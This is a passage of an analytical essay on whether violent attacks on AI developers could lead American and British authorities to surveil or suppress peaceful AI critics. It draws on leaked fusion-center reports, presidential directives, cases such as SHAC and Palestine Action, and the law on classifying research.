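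In one of the reports, analysts at the New York Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau warned that upheaval from AI over the next five years might set off big protests that turn into unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity", especially in large cities. As Gizmodo notes in its summary of the leak, the term "anti-tech violent extremism" does not appear in DHS's and the FBI's public guides to domestic extremism.

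The new category covers very different people. The New York bureau pointed to Ziz LaSota, who allegedly led a group with extreme opinions on AI and alleged links to several murders. Several fusion centers were also following town halls and budget committee meetings where residents complained about nearby data centers. According to Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming website that summarized WIRED's story, the centers also monitored the "Tesla Takedown" protests against Musk's role in the government. People who fear human extinction, people who worry about the local water supply and people who dislike Musk may have no aim in common, and most people in each group have never threatened anyone.

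The New York warning is a heavily qualified forecast that AI may cause chaos, that the chaos may fuel protests and that the protests may turn violent. It doesn't show that a violent anti-technology movement existed when the analysts wrote it. Agencies were still looking through intelligence for signs of violence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*. Analysts have a legitimate reason to consider dangers before they arrive, but agencies create a problem when they respond to a possible threat by watching people who are behaving lawfully.

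The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates individuals who "commit or intend to commit violence" or other activity that is a federal crime or threatens national security. The fusion centers appear to have gone further, but most of them belong to state and local governments, and the FBI is not responsible for them.

Whether the monitoring was routine or extraordinary depends on what it involved. Police officers may attend a public meeting like anyone else. But federal regulations bar criminal intelligence systems that receive certain federal funds from keeping information about a person's political views or associations, unless it relates directly to criminal conduct and there is reasonable suspicion that the person is involved. An analyst who notes the date of a zoning hearing to plan for a crowd is doing routine work, but keeping a file on a resident because of what she said there could break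 the rule, and would be much closer to the extraordinary measures that the standard theory requires.

Bigo would count the monitoring as securitization even if it broke no rule, but it would hardly fit the 1998 definition, because no official publicly asked an audience to accept that a threat existed. The public learned of the category only because someone leaked the reports.

### The memorandum and the counterterrorism strategy

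According to WIRED's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows*, the monitoring followed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), which Trump signed on September 25, 2025. A presidential memorandum can direct how federal agencies use their existing powers, but it cannot create a crime or a new category of illegal organization.

Trump used NSPM-7 to order a national strategy for investigating and prosecuting political violence. Gizmodo describes its focus as groups tied to "anti-Americanism" and "anti-capitalism", which are the memorandum's terms. WIRED describes the memorandum more broadly, as an instruction to the Department of Justice to target people for holding such views. On WIRED's reading, the views could be enough to make someone a target, whereas on Gizmodo's they help investigators decide where to look for violence. Either way, an AI critic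 who blames corporate greed for reckless development has more reason to worry than one who makes the same technical argument without mentioning capitalism.

In May 2026 Sebastian Gorka, Trump's counterterrorism adviser, released a counterterrorism strategy. It names three main threats to the United States: violent left-wing extremists, narcoterrorists and long-established Islamist terrorist groups. Opposition to technology is not one of the three, though officials could classify some critics of AI companies as violent left-wing extremists.

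Both documents could affect critics of AI without mentioning AI. Once the president has told agencies to look for extremism among opponents of capitalism, a fusion center can treat a protest against a technology company as relevant without further instruction.

### Did the attacks cause the monitoring?

The timing casts some doubt on the claim that they did, because private analysts were already warning of anti-AI violence before April 2026. In September 2025 a column from the risk intelligence company RANE, *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (2025), said AI would very likely stoke existing extremist ideologies and give rise to new ones. At that point there had been only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on infrastructure such as data centers. In November the security research organization The Soufan Center (2025) warned that data centers could become symbolic targets if people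 blamed AI for unemployment and inequality. It had found that calls to destroy the centers were among the most common themes in their opponents' online discussions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 24, 2025 | RANE warns of a violent backlash against AI |
| September 25, 2025 | Trump signs NSPM-7 |
| November 5, 2025 | The Soufan Center names data centers as possible targets |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI regulation |
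| April 6, 2026 | Someone shoots at Gibson's home in Indianapolis |
| April 10, 2026 | Alleged firebombing of Altman's home |
| April 13, 2026 | Prosecutors file charges, and Missakian makes his conditional promise |
| May 2026 | Gorka releases the counterterrorism strategy, and Trump backs out of the order on access to AI models |
| May 26, 2026 | WIRED reports on the leaked documents |
| July 8, 2026 | A state judge sets the date of the preliminary hearing |
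| October 22, 2026 | CSIS publishes its analysis of anti-AI violence |

Trump signed the memorandum more than six months before the attack on Altman, so the attack cannot have caused it. A Philadelphia bulletin on data centers also appears to predate the attack. Some of the events that drew the agencies' attention were older still. Police arrested LaSota in February 2025, and the Tesla Takedown protests peaked that spring. These dates don't establish when the leaked reports were written, since analysts can write about the previous year's events. But agencies had both the material for a category of anti-technology extremism and an instruction to look for it before anyone attacked Altman's home.

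The April attacks may still have led more centers to write reports, or made superiors more willing to approve them. WIRED found that the number of reports connecting anti-AI sentiment with terrorism was growing, but it would probably have grown anyway as protests against data centers spread. A better measure of the attacks' effect would compare reports from the months before and after April 2026 at centers in areas with similar numbers of protests. If most centers would have been monitoring data center meetings by the summer anyway, the attacks account for little of that monitoring.

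Trump signed NSPM-7 two weeks after the assassination of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, and the memorandum cites the killing. This supports the general idea behind the securitization argument, because an attack was followed by an order that put many people unconnected to the attack at greater risk of investigation. But Kirk's killing had nothing to do with AI. If violence over other causes is enough to draw counterterrorism agencies' attention to critics of AI, those critics can come under surveillance even if none of them is violent, and an attack on a developer makes less difference than the argument supposes.

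The same facts could support a more pessimistic forecast, in which a second or third attack has a larger effect than the first. In 2025 agencies had a broad instruction but little violence against AI companies to apply it to. They now have an alleged attacker who wrote a manifesto, and an existing category to put him in. After another attack, officials would not need to invent a term or explain why an AI protest belongs in a counterterrorism report.

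### Lawful groups and the companies

AI safety organizations condemned the attack on Altman at once. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, which warns of extreme risks from AI, said on the day of the attack that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI". About two years before the attack, Moreno-Gama had joined a forum on the chat platform Discord run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. He posted some 34 messages there. PauseAI said that he had no role in the group and that none of the messages contained an explicit call to violence, although it had flagged one as ambiguous.

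A LessWrong post of September 2025 predicted that companies would withdraw their services from AI safety organizations after an attack. The attack Moreno-Gama is accused of tested this prediction, because he had used one such group's forum on Discord. Discord banned him for what it called "off-platform behavior", a penalty for one user that fell far short of what the post predicted. However, the post concerned a more serious or sustained threat than a single attack without injuries, so the prediction could still come true in worse circumstances.

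Developers can also watch critics themselves. Major AI companies are hiring experts in national security and counterterrorism, according to AlterNet, which drew on reporting by The Guardian. The hiring alone doesn't show whether the new staff will handle building security and travel or study protesters. Some of the industry's concern about security predates April. SpaceX had doubled its spending on Musk's private security firm over the two years to 2025.

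A September 2026 report that Anthropic monitors activists would be more directly relevant, but it should count as an allegation unless the company or its internal records confirm it. What the company did with any information it collected would matter as much as whether it collected any. A company that reads protesters' public posts is not using state power. But if it gave their names to a fusion center, it would be helping to decide whom the state watches, and the protesters would have few ways to find out.

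### Whether a campaign exists

Officials would have better grounds for treating anti-AI violence as a movement if attackers were cooperating or copying one another. In June, Abrams argued that anti-technology violence was accelerating, citing among other examples a plot against a martial arts event at the White House that the FBI said it had disrupted. A court document alleged that one suspect had been in contact with an anti-government group that complained, among other things, about data centers using up communities' water. That connection to AI is thin, and a count of anti-AI plots could easily grow if analysts included every suspect who had been in contact with opponents of data centers.

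*Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), the CSIS analysis, examined the record of anti-AI violence and how new terrorist causes emerge. According to Exame, the analysis treats both April attacks as terrorism. CSIS defines terrorism as violence by non-state actors who intend to kill and to advance a political goal by intimidating or coercing a wider public. This definition is looser than Missakian's condition because the goal need not involve the government, so CSIS could call an attack terrorism when a prosecutor might not. But McCabe found no link between the two attackers, no organization directing them and no series of independent attackers inspiring one another.

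Vandalism was far more common. By early September 2026 people had destroyed more than 240 license plate cameras made by Flock Safety, which use AI to identify vehicles. Most of that damage probably reflects anger about surveillance, and breaking a camera is far less serious than trying to kill someone. White supremacists in Michigan and Texas had also combined opposition to data centers with antisemitic messages. An agency could cite them as evidence of a connection between AI protest and extremism, but they were exploiting a popular local cause that others had started.

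Other security analysts were similarly cautious. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* points out that two incidents do not establish a unified movement. *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention*, published by HSToday, a trade publication for homeland security officials, says that the incidents do not prove that all anti-AI sentiment is dangerous. One might expect security professionals to accept a broad claim about anti-technology extremism most readily. Their doubts don't bind any police department, but they give officials and judges a respectable reason to reject the claim.

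McCabe recommends that the authorities protect vulnerable people and sites, keep political channels open and avoid treating peaceful opposition as a sign of radicalization. The assessment would change if attackers began to coordinate or to copy earlier methods, if organized groups openly endorsed violence, or if more opponents of AI came to believe that protests and elections could not stop it. Surveillance of town halls could encourage that belief.

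## Suppression of advocacy after militant campaigns

The history of other militant campaigns can be used to test the prediction that attacks on AI developers would lead the state to suppress peaceful campaigning. A militant campaign is a sustained political campaign in which some participants use sabotage, intimidation or violence. The prediction requires spillover, in which the state extends measures against violent people to lawful groups that share their cause.

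### Evidence from many countries

*State Repression and Political Order* (2007), by the political scientist Christian Davenport, reviews about four decades of quantitative research on state repression. A typical study estimates how closely the amount of protest, rioting and armed rebellion in each country and year is related to how harshly the government acted, after allowing for differences in wealth, population and political system. Such studies almost always find that governments respond to challenges with repression, which Davenport calls the "law of coercive responsiveness". Democracies generally repress less than other governments, but they too react to threats.

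The law is weaker evidence about AI than its name suggests. Repression in these studies ranges from curfews to mass killing, and many of the challenges are civil wars. A government that tortures captured rebels fits the law, but such cases are a poor guide to whether an elected government would investigate a nonprofit after one firebombing. Governments also repress people they expect to cause trouble later, so protest and repression can rise together even if the protest didn't cause the repression.

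Research on terrorism comes closer to the prediction. *Does Terrorism Threaten Human Rights?* (Dreher, Gassebner and Siemers, 2010) covered 111 countries from 1973 to 2002 and found that terrorism significantly, though not dramatically, reduced governments' respect for the most basic rights, such as freedom from torture and political imprisonment. It found no effect on a group of rights that includes freedom of speech. *Transnational Terror and Human Rights* (Piazza and Walsh, 2009) likewise found that governments unlawfully killed and abducted more people after transnational attacks, but did not restrict speech or assembly more than before.

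These results count against a broad version of the prediction, in which an attack makes a whole country less free to argue. They provide little evidence about a narrower version, in which only certain groups are affected, because the usual data score each country's freedom of speech once a year, with only three possible values. That score would not change if the police opened files on a few campaign groups.

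*The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), by Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter, describes a strategy called provocation, in which attackers try to goad a government into a harsh and indiscriminate response so that undecided people come to see the government as their enemy. The Basque separatist group ETA, one of the paper's examples, gained support when Francisco Franco's dictatorship cracked down on Basques in general. A government that can identify the attackers has less reason to punish the people around them, so good intelligence makes provocation less likely to work.

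Kydd and Walter rely on theory and selected cases, and do not estimate how often provocation succeeds. They also assume the attackers want repression. Someone who attacks an AI developer may only want the developer to stop, but an indiscriminate response would harm lawful campaigners just as much.

### Animal-rights and environmental militancy

In 1999 British activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals. They pressured the company and its customers, banks, insurers and shareholders. Much of this was lawful protest, but some supporters damaged property and threatened employees at their homes, and in 2001 attackers badly beat the company's managing director. The campaign soon had an American branch. Over the same period, people acting in the name of the Animal Liberation Front and the Earth Liberation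 Front, two networks without formal membership, burned buildings across the western United States.

American officials described these campaigns as terrorism. In 2005 John Lewis, a senior FBI official, told a Senate committee that environmental and animal-rights extremism was the country's leading domestic terrorism threat. Militants in these movements had not killed anyone in the United States, while a far-right extremist had killed 168 people in Oklahoma City ten years earlier.

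Prosecutors used existing laws to convict SHAC's American leaders. In March 2006 a federal jury in New Jersey found six campaigners and the organization SHAC USA guilty, mainly under a 1992 law protecting animal enterprises and laws against stalking. The prosecution relied heavily on SHAC's website, which had published personal details of targets and celebrated illegal acts. The defendants received between one and six years in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2009. It accepted that some of the website's content was protected speech, but found that the defendants had also made threats and coordinated unlawful acts.

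Congress nevertheless passed a stronger law, the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, eight months after the verdict. It covered attacks on businesses connected with an animal enterprise, SHAC's main method, and added an offense of putting people in fear through threats, vandalism or intimidation. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote, with almost no opposition. The law expressly exempts peaceful picketing and other conduct that the First Amendment protects.

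The FBI again used existing law against the arsonists. In Operation Backfire, it combined several investigations into fires set between 1996 and 2001, and prosecutors charged the suspects with arson and related crimes. In 2007, ten defendants who had pleaded guilty in Oregon received prison sentences of about 3 to 13 years. The judge lengthened some of these sentences for terrorism after considering whether each defendant's crimes were meant to influence the government.

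Britain went further than the United States in one respect by creating two offenses in 2005 that apply only to animal research, each punishable by up to five years in prison. One covers threats against people because of their connection with a research organization. The other covers crimes, and civil wrongs that cause loss, committed to harm such an organization by making others stop doing business with it. A damaging trespass that would normally lead only to a lawsuit could therefore lead to prison if it was meant to make a supplier drop an animal laboratory. But SHAC's British leaders, who were imprisoned in 2009 for up to 11 years, were convicted of conspiracy to blackmail, an offense that isn't specific to animal research. The state also helped Huntingdon stay in business.

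The effect on lawful groups was real but hard to measure. Prosecutors rarely used the 2006 Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act. In 2010 a federal judge dismissed charges against four activists because the indictment did not say clearly enough what they had done. Five other activists later sued, saying that fear of the law had stopped them from protesting. The courts held that they could not bring the case because they had not shown a sufficient risk of prosecution. That ruling limits how the government can credibly use the law, but it does not help people who avoid protesting because they know only the law's title.

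A 2010 review by the Justice Department's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, provides better evidence of spillover. It covered the FBI's inquiries between 2001 and 2006 into several advocacy groups, including Greenpeace, the animal-rights organization PETA and the Thomas Merton Center, a peace group in Pittsburgh. The Inspector General found that some inquiries had a weak factual basis and that agents kept some open longer than they could justify. The FBI had also classified some cases of possible trespass or vandalism as domestic terrorism, which could put the people involved on a watch list. The Inspector General did not find, however, that the FBI had generally chosen these groups because of their opinions.

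The review examined only a few groups that had already aroused concern in Congress, so it cannot show how common such inquiries were. It also leaves the role of militancy unclear. PETA and Greenpeace shared causes with people who had committed arson, but the Merton Center came to the FBI's attention when a supervisor sent a new agent to an antiwar event on a slow day. Later FBI statements misleadingly linked that visit to a terrorism investigation. In that case, the spillover came from the general hunt for terrorists after September 11, 2001, not from violence on behalf of the group's own cause.

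### Palestine Action

Britain provides a much stronger recent case. Activists founded Palestine Action in 2020 and directed most of their campaign at the British arm of Elbit Systems, an Israeli defense company. They occupied buildings, sprayed paint and broke windows, and also targeted banks and other companies they believed helped Elbit. According to The Straits Times' *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court* (2026), lawyers for Huda Ammori, a co-founder, said officials had judged only 3 of the group's 385 actions over five years to be terrorism.

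Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 counts serious damage to property as terrorism if the purpose is political and the act is designed to influence the government or intimidate part of the public. Sabotage of an empty data center could therefore meet the British definition. The American definition, by contrast, requires danger to human life.

Officials were already preparing a ban on Palestine Action before June 20, 2025, when three activists broke into a Royal Air Force base and damaged two military planes with paint. The Court of Appeal's *Ammori v SSHD* (2026) recounts that in February the Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, asked a group of officials to consider which organizations to proscribe, or ban as terrorist. Counterterrorism police told the group that existing law let them prosecute individuals, but they were concerned that criminal charges failed to address the organization's capability.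 In March the group unanimously concluded that the case for a ban was sound. Cooper confirmed the ban on the day of the break-in, and it took effect on July 5 after both Houses of Parliament approved it. The same order banned two white supremacist groups, so members of Parliament could not vote to ban those groups without also banning Palestine Action.

The judges concluded that the break-in had clearly played a material part in triggering the decision when it came. It may have had little effect on whether the group was ever banned, since Cooper had already received three written submissions. The five-year campaign as a whole made a larger difference. For AI, this suggests watching what officials have already drafted before an attack.

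Proscription exposed people who had never damaged anything to new criminal charges. Membership of a banned group carries up to 14 years in prison. So does expressing an opinion that supports the group, if the speaker is reckless about whether listeners will be encouraged to support it too. Holding a sign that arouses reasonable suspicion of support carries up to six months. These are extraordinary measures in the standard theory's sense, because each act is lawful when the group is not banned.

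Police made 2,779 arrests for offenses linked to the ban on Palestine Action in 2025, against 255 other terrorism-related arrests, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Latest terrorism-related arrest data released*. The Home Office said the change had "materially altered" the number and demographic makeup of terrorism arrests. The Circuit (2026), a security trade newsletter, reported that people arrested over Palestine Action in the year to March 2026 had an average age of 59, compared with 31 for everyone else. By November 2026, arrests linked to the ban had passed 4,000.

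These numbers show how far a ban can reach, but many of those arrested had joined demonstrations organized to defy the ban and expected the police to detain them. Arrests also do not always lead to convictions. In June 2026 more than 700 cases were pending in the criminal courts of England and Wales, and many other people were still waiting to learn whether they would be charged.

The ban also affected people who were not demonstrating. The Straits Times reported that the novelist Sally Rooney's books could no longer be sold in Britain because she planned to give royalties to the group. Ammori's barrister argued at the Supreme Court that journalists, academics and artists with no links to Palestine Action had become afraid to speak, according to Yeni Şafak's *Palestine Action challenges UK terror ban at Supreme Court*. Even the judges who upheld the ban accepted that it would have a "chilling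 effect" on some supporters of the Palestinian cause.

The courts have disagreed about whether the ban was justified. In February 2026 three High Court judges found it unlawful in *R (Ammori) v SSHD* (2026). They held that Cooper had departed from her own policy, and that the group's terrorist acts had not yet reached the scale and persistence needed to justify such a serious interference with free speech. The ban stayed in force while the government appealed.

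Five judges of the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in June. They weighed the increasing seriousness of the group's actions and the risk of future harm, and gave the Home Secretary wide latitude because the case concerned national security. A summary of the ruling, *Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), emphasizes that people could still protest against Elbit or the war in Gaza. The judges rejected the government's argument that support for the group fell outside the right to free expression altogether, but they held that the rights of peaceful supporters did not outweigh the case for the ban.

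The Supreme Court heard Ammori's appeal on November 4 and 5, 2026, and postponed its decision, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). Some of the justices' questions suggested they took the violence seriously. During a 2024 raid on an Elbit site, one activist struck a police officer with a sledgehammer and injured her spine. When a lawyer for Ammori said the other activists had not intended this, the court's president replied that it might be "liable to happen" if people went in with sledgehammers, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestine Action refuses to apologise for sledgehammer attack against policewoman*. The ban remains in force until the court rules.

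The case supports the securitization argument more strongly than anything American officials did after the attack on Altman. A minister presented a protest group as a security threat, Parliament accepted that claim, and police arrested thousands of people for acts that had been lawful weeks before. If the Supreme Court quashes the ban, securitization will have failed at the stage of acceptance, but only after more than a year of arrests.

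If the British government banned a group that had damaged data centers, a protester holding a sign with the group's name would risk arrest. Another protester whose sign called for a treaty on AI would commit no offense, but might leave after seeing the arrest. The government could not lawfully extend the ban to an AI safety organization merely because it shared the group's fears. However, the ban would apply to the organization's members if they praised the banned group, and to its managers if they knowingly arranged a meeting where one of the group's members would speak.

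### Anti-nuclear protest

In the 1970s and 1980s, governments in several rich democracies faced similar movements against nuclear power but treated them differently. Dieter Rucht, a German sociologist, compared these movements and concluded that a government's strategy toward its opponents influenced the course of a movement at least as much as the country's political system did. Governments that talked with their opponents early and made concessions avoided the worst escalation, while those that dismissed or repressed them tended to face more radical opponents.

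The French government was among the harsher ones. In July 1977 tens of thousands of people marched on the site of Superphénix, an experimental reactor at Creys-Malville. The authorities had banned demonstrations around the site, and the local prefect blamed German militants for much of the trouble. Police grenades killed one protester and injured many others. The government used its existing police powers, and Parliament created no new terrorism offense in response. Mass protest at French reactor sites weakened afterwards, but a few opponents turned to sabotage, and in 1982 someone fired rockets at the unfinished reactor.

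West Germany used force against anti-nuclear protesters but left them other ways to influence policy. At Wyhl in 1975, police cleared protesters off the site of a planned reactor, but a much larger crowd reoccupied it, and the state never built the plant. Later demonstrations at Brokdorf led to violent clashes. In September 1977, police stopped and searched huge numbers of people on their way to a protest at Kalkar, during a national manhunt for the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group that had kidnapped a leading industrialist. The demonstrators had no part in the kidnapping, but it made mass searches much easier for officials to defend.

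In 1985 the West German parliament restricted masks at demonstrations. But that same year the country's highest court ruled, in a case about Brokdorf, that the authorities could not ban a largely peaceful demonstration merely because a minority might turn violent. Lawful opponents of nuclear power had also gained a voice in the national parliament when the Green party entered it in 1983. Austria's government gave opponents a more direct say in 1978 by holding a referendum on the country's first nuclear plant. Voters narrowly rejected the plant, and it never opened.

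Rucht's comparison doesn't prove that concessions prevent violence. Governments may find it easier to talk to movements that are already peaceful, and harsh police tactics may be partly a response to existing militants. The comparison also covers few countries, and they differed in many other ways, including their dependence on nuclear power. Still, West Germany's experience shows that a democracy can use force against a movement while protecting its right to assemble. A forecast of what a government will do after attacks on AI developers should therefore allow for its police, courts and legislature to respond differently from one another.

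### Why destroying crops brought a milder response

Between 1999 and 2003 the British government sponsored large trials of genetically modified crops to test how growing them affected farmland wildlife. Opponents damaged or destroyed many of the plots, sometimes openly and sometimes at night. The best-known defendants were Lord Melchett, the head of Greenpeace in Britain, and 27 other people who cut down part of a maize crop in Norfolk in 1999. They argued that they had acted to protect neighboring crops from contamination, and in 2000 a jury acquitted them of criminal damage.

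Ministers condemned such damage but continued the trials and kept publishing their locations. In 2003 they sponsored a national public debate on the technology. Parliament created no offense specific to crop research, and no Home Secretary banned a group for destroying crops, although the Terrorism Act 2000 already treated serious property damage as potential terrorism. While the act was before Parliament, critics had warned that it might cover crop destruction.

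| | Campaign against Huntingdon | Palestine Action | Destruction of crop trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | A company, its staff and its business partners | Arms companies and their business partners | Experimental crops |
| Harm to people | Threats at home and a serious assault | Serious injury to a police officer | Little or none |
| What officials wanted to protect | Medical research and investment | Defense suppliers and national security | Field trials of a new technology |
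| Main British response | New offenses, long prison sentences for blackmail | A ban as a terrorist organization | Ordinary criminal charges, some of which failed |

The absence of attacks on people probably explains part of the difference. A scientist whose maize plot is destroyed loses months of work but need not fear for her children. This cannot explain all of it, because officials based their classification of Palestine Action as terrorist on three acts that qualified because of damage to property. Secrecy does not clearly distinguish the cases either. The Court of Appeal stressed Palestine Action's covert cells, but many of the people who destroyed crops also came at night and avoided arrest.

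Public opinion and the political importance of the target seem to have mattered more. Many British people distrusted genetically modified food, and supermarkets were already removing it from their own products. Many would have doubted a minister who called the protesters terrorists, and the acquittals in Norfolk suggest that a jury might have too. The government had also not yet decided whether to allow commercial growing of the crops, so opponents could still hope to win lawfully. Palestine Action, in contrast, attacked companies that supplied Britain's armed forces and its allies, which made a national-security claim much easier to accept.

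The type of attack mattered too. In the United States, members of the Earth Liberation Front burned a University of Washington research building in 2001 because they believed a scientist there was genetically engineering trees. Federal investigators treated the fire as terrorism. The grievance resembled the one in Norfolk, but arson is far more dangerous than cutting maize, and the fire came a few months before the September 11 attacks changed the FBI's priorities.

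The alleged firebombing of Altman's home resembles the intimidation of Huntingdon's staff, and few people will defend it. Damage to an unpopular data center with nobody inside would be closer to the crop cases, particularly if residents and local politicians had opposed its construction. But if the data center also served the armed forces, officials could describe even minor sabotage as an attack on national security, and this will become easier as the military relies more on AI.

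### The separate-faction objection

The LessWrong commenter who compared AI with environmentalism argued that a violent faction would stay separate from the mainstream and so do it little harm. Some evidence on public opinion supports this. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg's *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022) reports online experiments in which participants read about animal-rights or climate groups. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about a group that used radical tactics, apparently because the moderate one looked more reasonable by comparison. Experiments with imaginary groups can't reproduce the fear that follows a real attempted murder, but these show that people can tell factions apart.

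The history of the animal movement also supports the objection. While SHAC was at its height, Parliament banned hunting with dogs in 2004 and passed a broad animal welfare law in 2006. Within the same two years, legislators punished militants and gave peaceful campaigners much of what they had asked for. If the AI case followed this pattern, an attack would lead to harsh treatment of a few people while the campaign for regulation continued.

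The objection is much weaker for police and intelligence agencies, which make a different kind of judgment from voters. An investigator looking for the next attacker has reason to examine the people the last one spent time with. In the United States, this led the FBI to open poorly supported inquiries into lawful groups, the Inspector General found. In Britain, police kept records on John Catt, an elderly peace campaigner with no criminal convictions, in a domestic extremism database. He had attended protests against an arms factory, and some supporters of the group that organized them committed crimes. In 2019, when Catt was 94, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that keeping the records had violated his right to private life.

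For the distinction to help, a faction must also be visibly separate, and AI safety has few clear boundaries. Moreno-Gama had used PauseAI's forum, and American fusion centers already grouped people who fear extinction with residents worried about their water. An analyst might see connections to a suspect in a campaigner who considers herself a moderate but has joined three online groups, attended one public meeting and shared an article by Yudkowsky.

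These cases suggest that the most likely spillover is extra surveillance of people near the violent faction, with a smaller chance of prosecution for those who openly support it. None of these governments outlawed the cause itself. British campaigners could still oppose animal testing or the war in Gaza, and Americans could still join Greenpeace. This evidence therefore doesn't support the prediction that attacks would suppress AI safety advocacy altogether. But surveillance alone might badly damage a small movement that depends on a few donors and volunteers, if it frightened enough of them away.

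### Whether repression breeds violence

Two researchers on violent opposition to technology warn that treating AI's critics as extremists would also be dangerous. One of them, Mauro Lubrano, who wrote *Stop the Machines*, told WIRED that anti-technology violence was unacceptable but should not be "an excuse to securitize AI and emerging technologies" and silence critics, as Attack of the Fanboy reported. Fusion centers had been circulating an invitation to a lecture by Lubrano, so some of the officials he was warning were already interested in his work.

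Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, argues that a grievance is most likely to turn violent when people believe they have no lawful way to address it. If officials treat peaceful opposition as extremism, they strengthen that belief. At a George Washington University event covered by The National, he and Lubrano both cautioned against equating organized opposition to data centers or calls for regulation with extremism. Lubrano said that people harmed by technological progress have a right to help shape it, and that listening to them could reduce extremism. Veilleux-Lepage criticized technology executives who regard regulation as a concession to extremists, and defended New York's temporary halt to data center construction as a way to make someone answerable for the harm.

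Their warning is plausible, but research on repression does not support it in every case. Davenport's review found that repression sometimes increases dissent, sometimes reduces it and sometimes has no clear effect. In a 2009 study, LaFree, Dugan and Korte examined six British operations and policies against republican violence in Northern Ireland. They more often found evidence that these measures increased attacks than that they reduced them, though one large military operation appeared to reduce them. Unlike opponents of AI, republicans in Northern Ireland had an armed organization with deep local support.

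The campaigns described above also give mixed evidence on whether suppression reduces militant action. Arson in the name of the Earth Liberation Front declined after Operation Backfire, and SHAC ended its campaign in 2014 after its leaders had gone to prison. In both cases the authorities mainly punished people who had taken part in crimes, and most lawful campaigners could continue. The ban on Palestine Action reached much further and has not ended sabotage. A new group called People Against Genocide said it had broken into a defense company and damaged equipment, according to UA.News' *Palestine Action challenges ban in UK Supreme Court*. The ban may not have caused the break-in, since the same people might have done it under the old name.

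Even if surveillance of peaceful groups pushed only a few more people to violence, it could matter for AI, because only a few people have allegedly turned to violence so far. If, to use invented numbers, 200,000 people actively opposed AI development and one in 100,000 of them attacked someone in a given year, there would be two attackers. If surveillance raised the proportion to two in 100,000, there would be four, and the other 199,996 people would still have done nothing violent. Better intelligence might also stop some attacks, so the total could fall. But if the total rose, officials could cite each new attack as a reason to extend surveillance, even though surveillance had helped cause the increase.

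## Secrecy around AI development

Attacks could make AI development more secret in very different ways. A developer might hide its staff and buildings, or stop sharing research and safety information with outsiders. The government might also classify the work, which would let officials decide who may see it and punish anyone who reveals it.

Concealing staff and buildings mostly protects people. In November 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had told employees in San Francisco to stay indoors after an alleged threat, and to remove their badges and avoid wearing company logos when they left. Such precautions don't make it harder to judge whether a model is safe. Concealment hinders oversight only in marginal cases, for example if a company hid the site of a planned data center from its future neighbors.

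Withholding safety information does more harm, because outside researchers depend on developers for test results, accounts of accidents and access to unreleased models. Most of this would not help someone planning an attack. But developers were becoming less open before anyone attacked them. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or the details of its training, citing competition and safety.

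Classification would damage public oversight the most, because officials would decide what to keep secret and people who disclosed it could be punished. It is also the hardest of the three to bring about.

### What the government may classify

The basic rules are in the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), better known as Executive Order 13526. An official may classify information only if all of these conditions hold:

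- The official has the authority to classify.
- The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
- The information falls into one of eight categories, which include "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security".
- The official can identify or describe damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

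A new training method at a frontier developer could easily meet the last two conditions, but it would normally fail the one about ownership and control, because the developer paid for the research and keeps the results. The government can meet that condition for some work by becoming a customer. If the Pentagon hires a company to adapt a model for military planning, officials can classify what the company produces under that contract, but the contract doesn't give them control over the company's other research.

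An attack changes none of this, but it could lead officials to classify more of the government's own information, such as an assessment of who might attack next. One of the eight categories of information that can be classified covers the vulnerabilities of installations and infrastructure and the plans for protecting them. The public would then know less about the threat and the government's response, though no less about AI itself.

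Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the rule about ownership. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing, making or using them, or about producing nuclear material, is "restricted data" from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen working from public sources. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It later dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the restricted-data rule is constitutional.

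The act could cover the results of a test in which experts tried to get bomb designs out of a chatbot, but it does not cover the methods for building the chatbot. Congress would have to pass a new law to make AI research secret in the same way, from the moment it is produced.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects American ones, once faced a similar problem with encryption. In the late 1970s it considered asking Congress for power over academic papers on the subject, but the idea looked politically hopeless. It settled for a voluntary arrangement in which researchers sent it papers before publication. The arrangement ended after about a decade, as businesses began to use encryption widely. AI is already in far wider commercial use than encryption was then. But Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that governments will find AI much easier to control,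 because it depends on large data centers, huge investments and government goodwill.

### Patents and infrastructure

The Invention Secrecy Act also covers private work, but only after someone applies for a patent. The Patent Office screens each application and sends sensitive ones to a defense or other interested agency. If the head of that agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The inventor then gets no patent and can be fined or imprisoned for discussing the invention. An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly.

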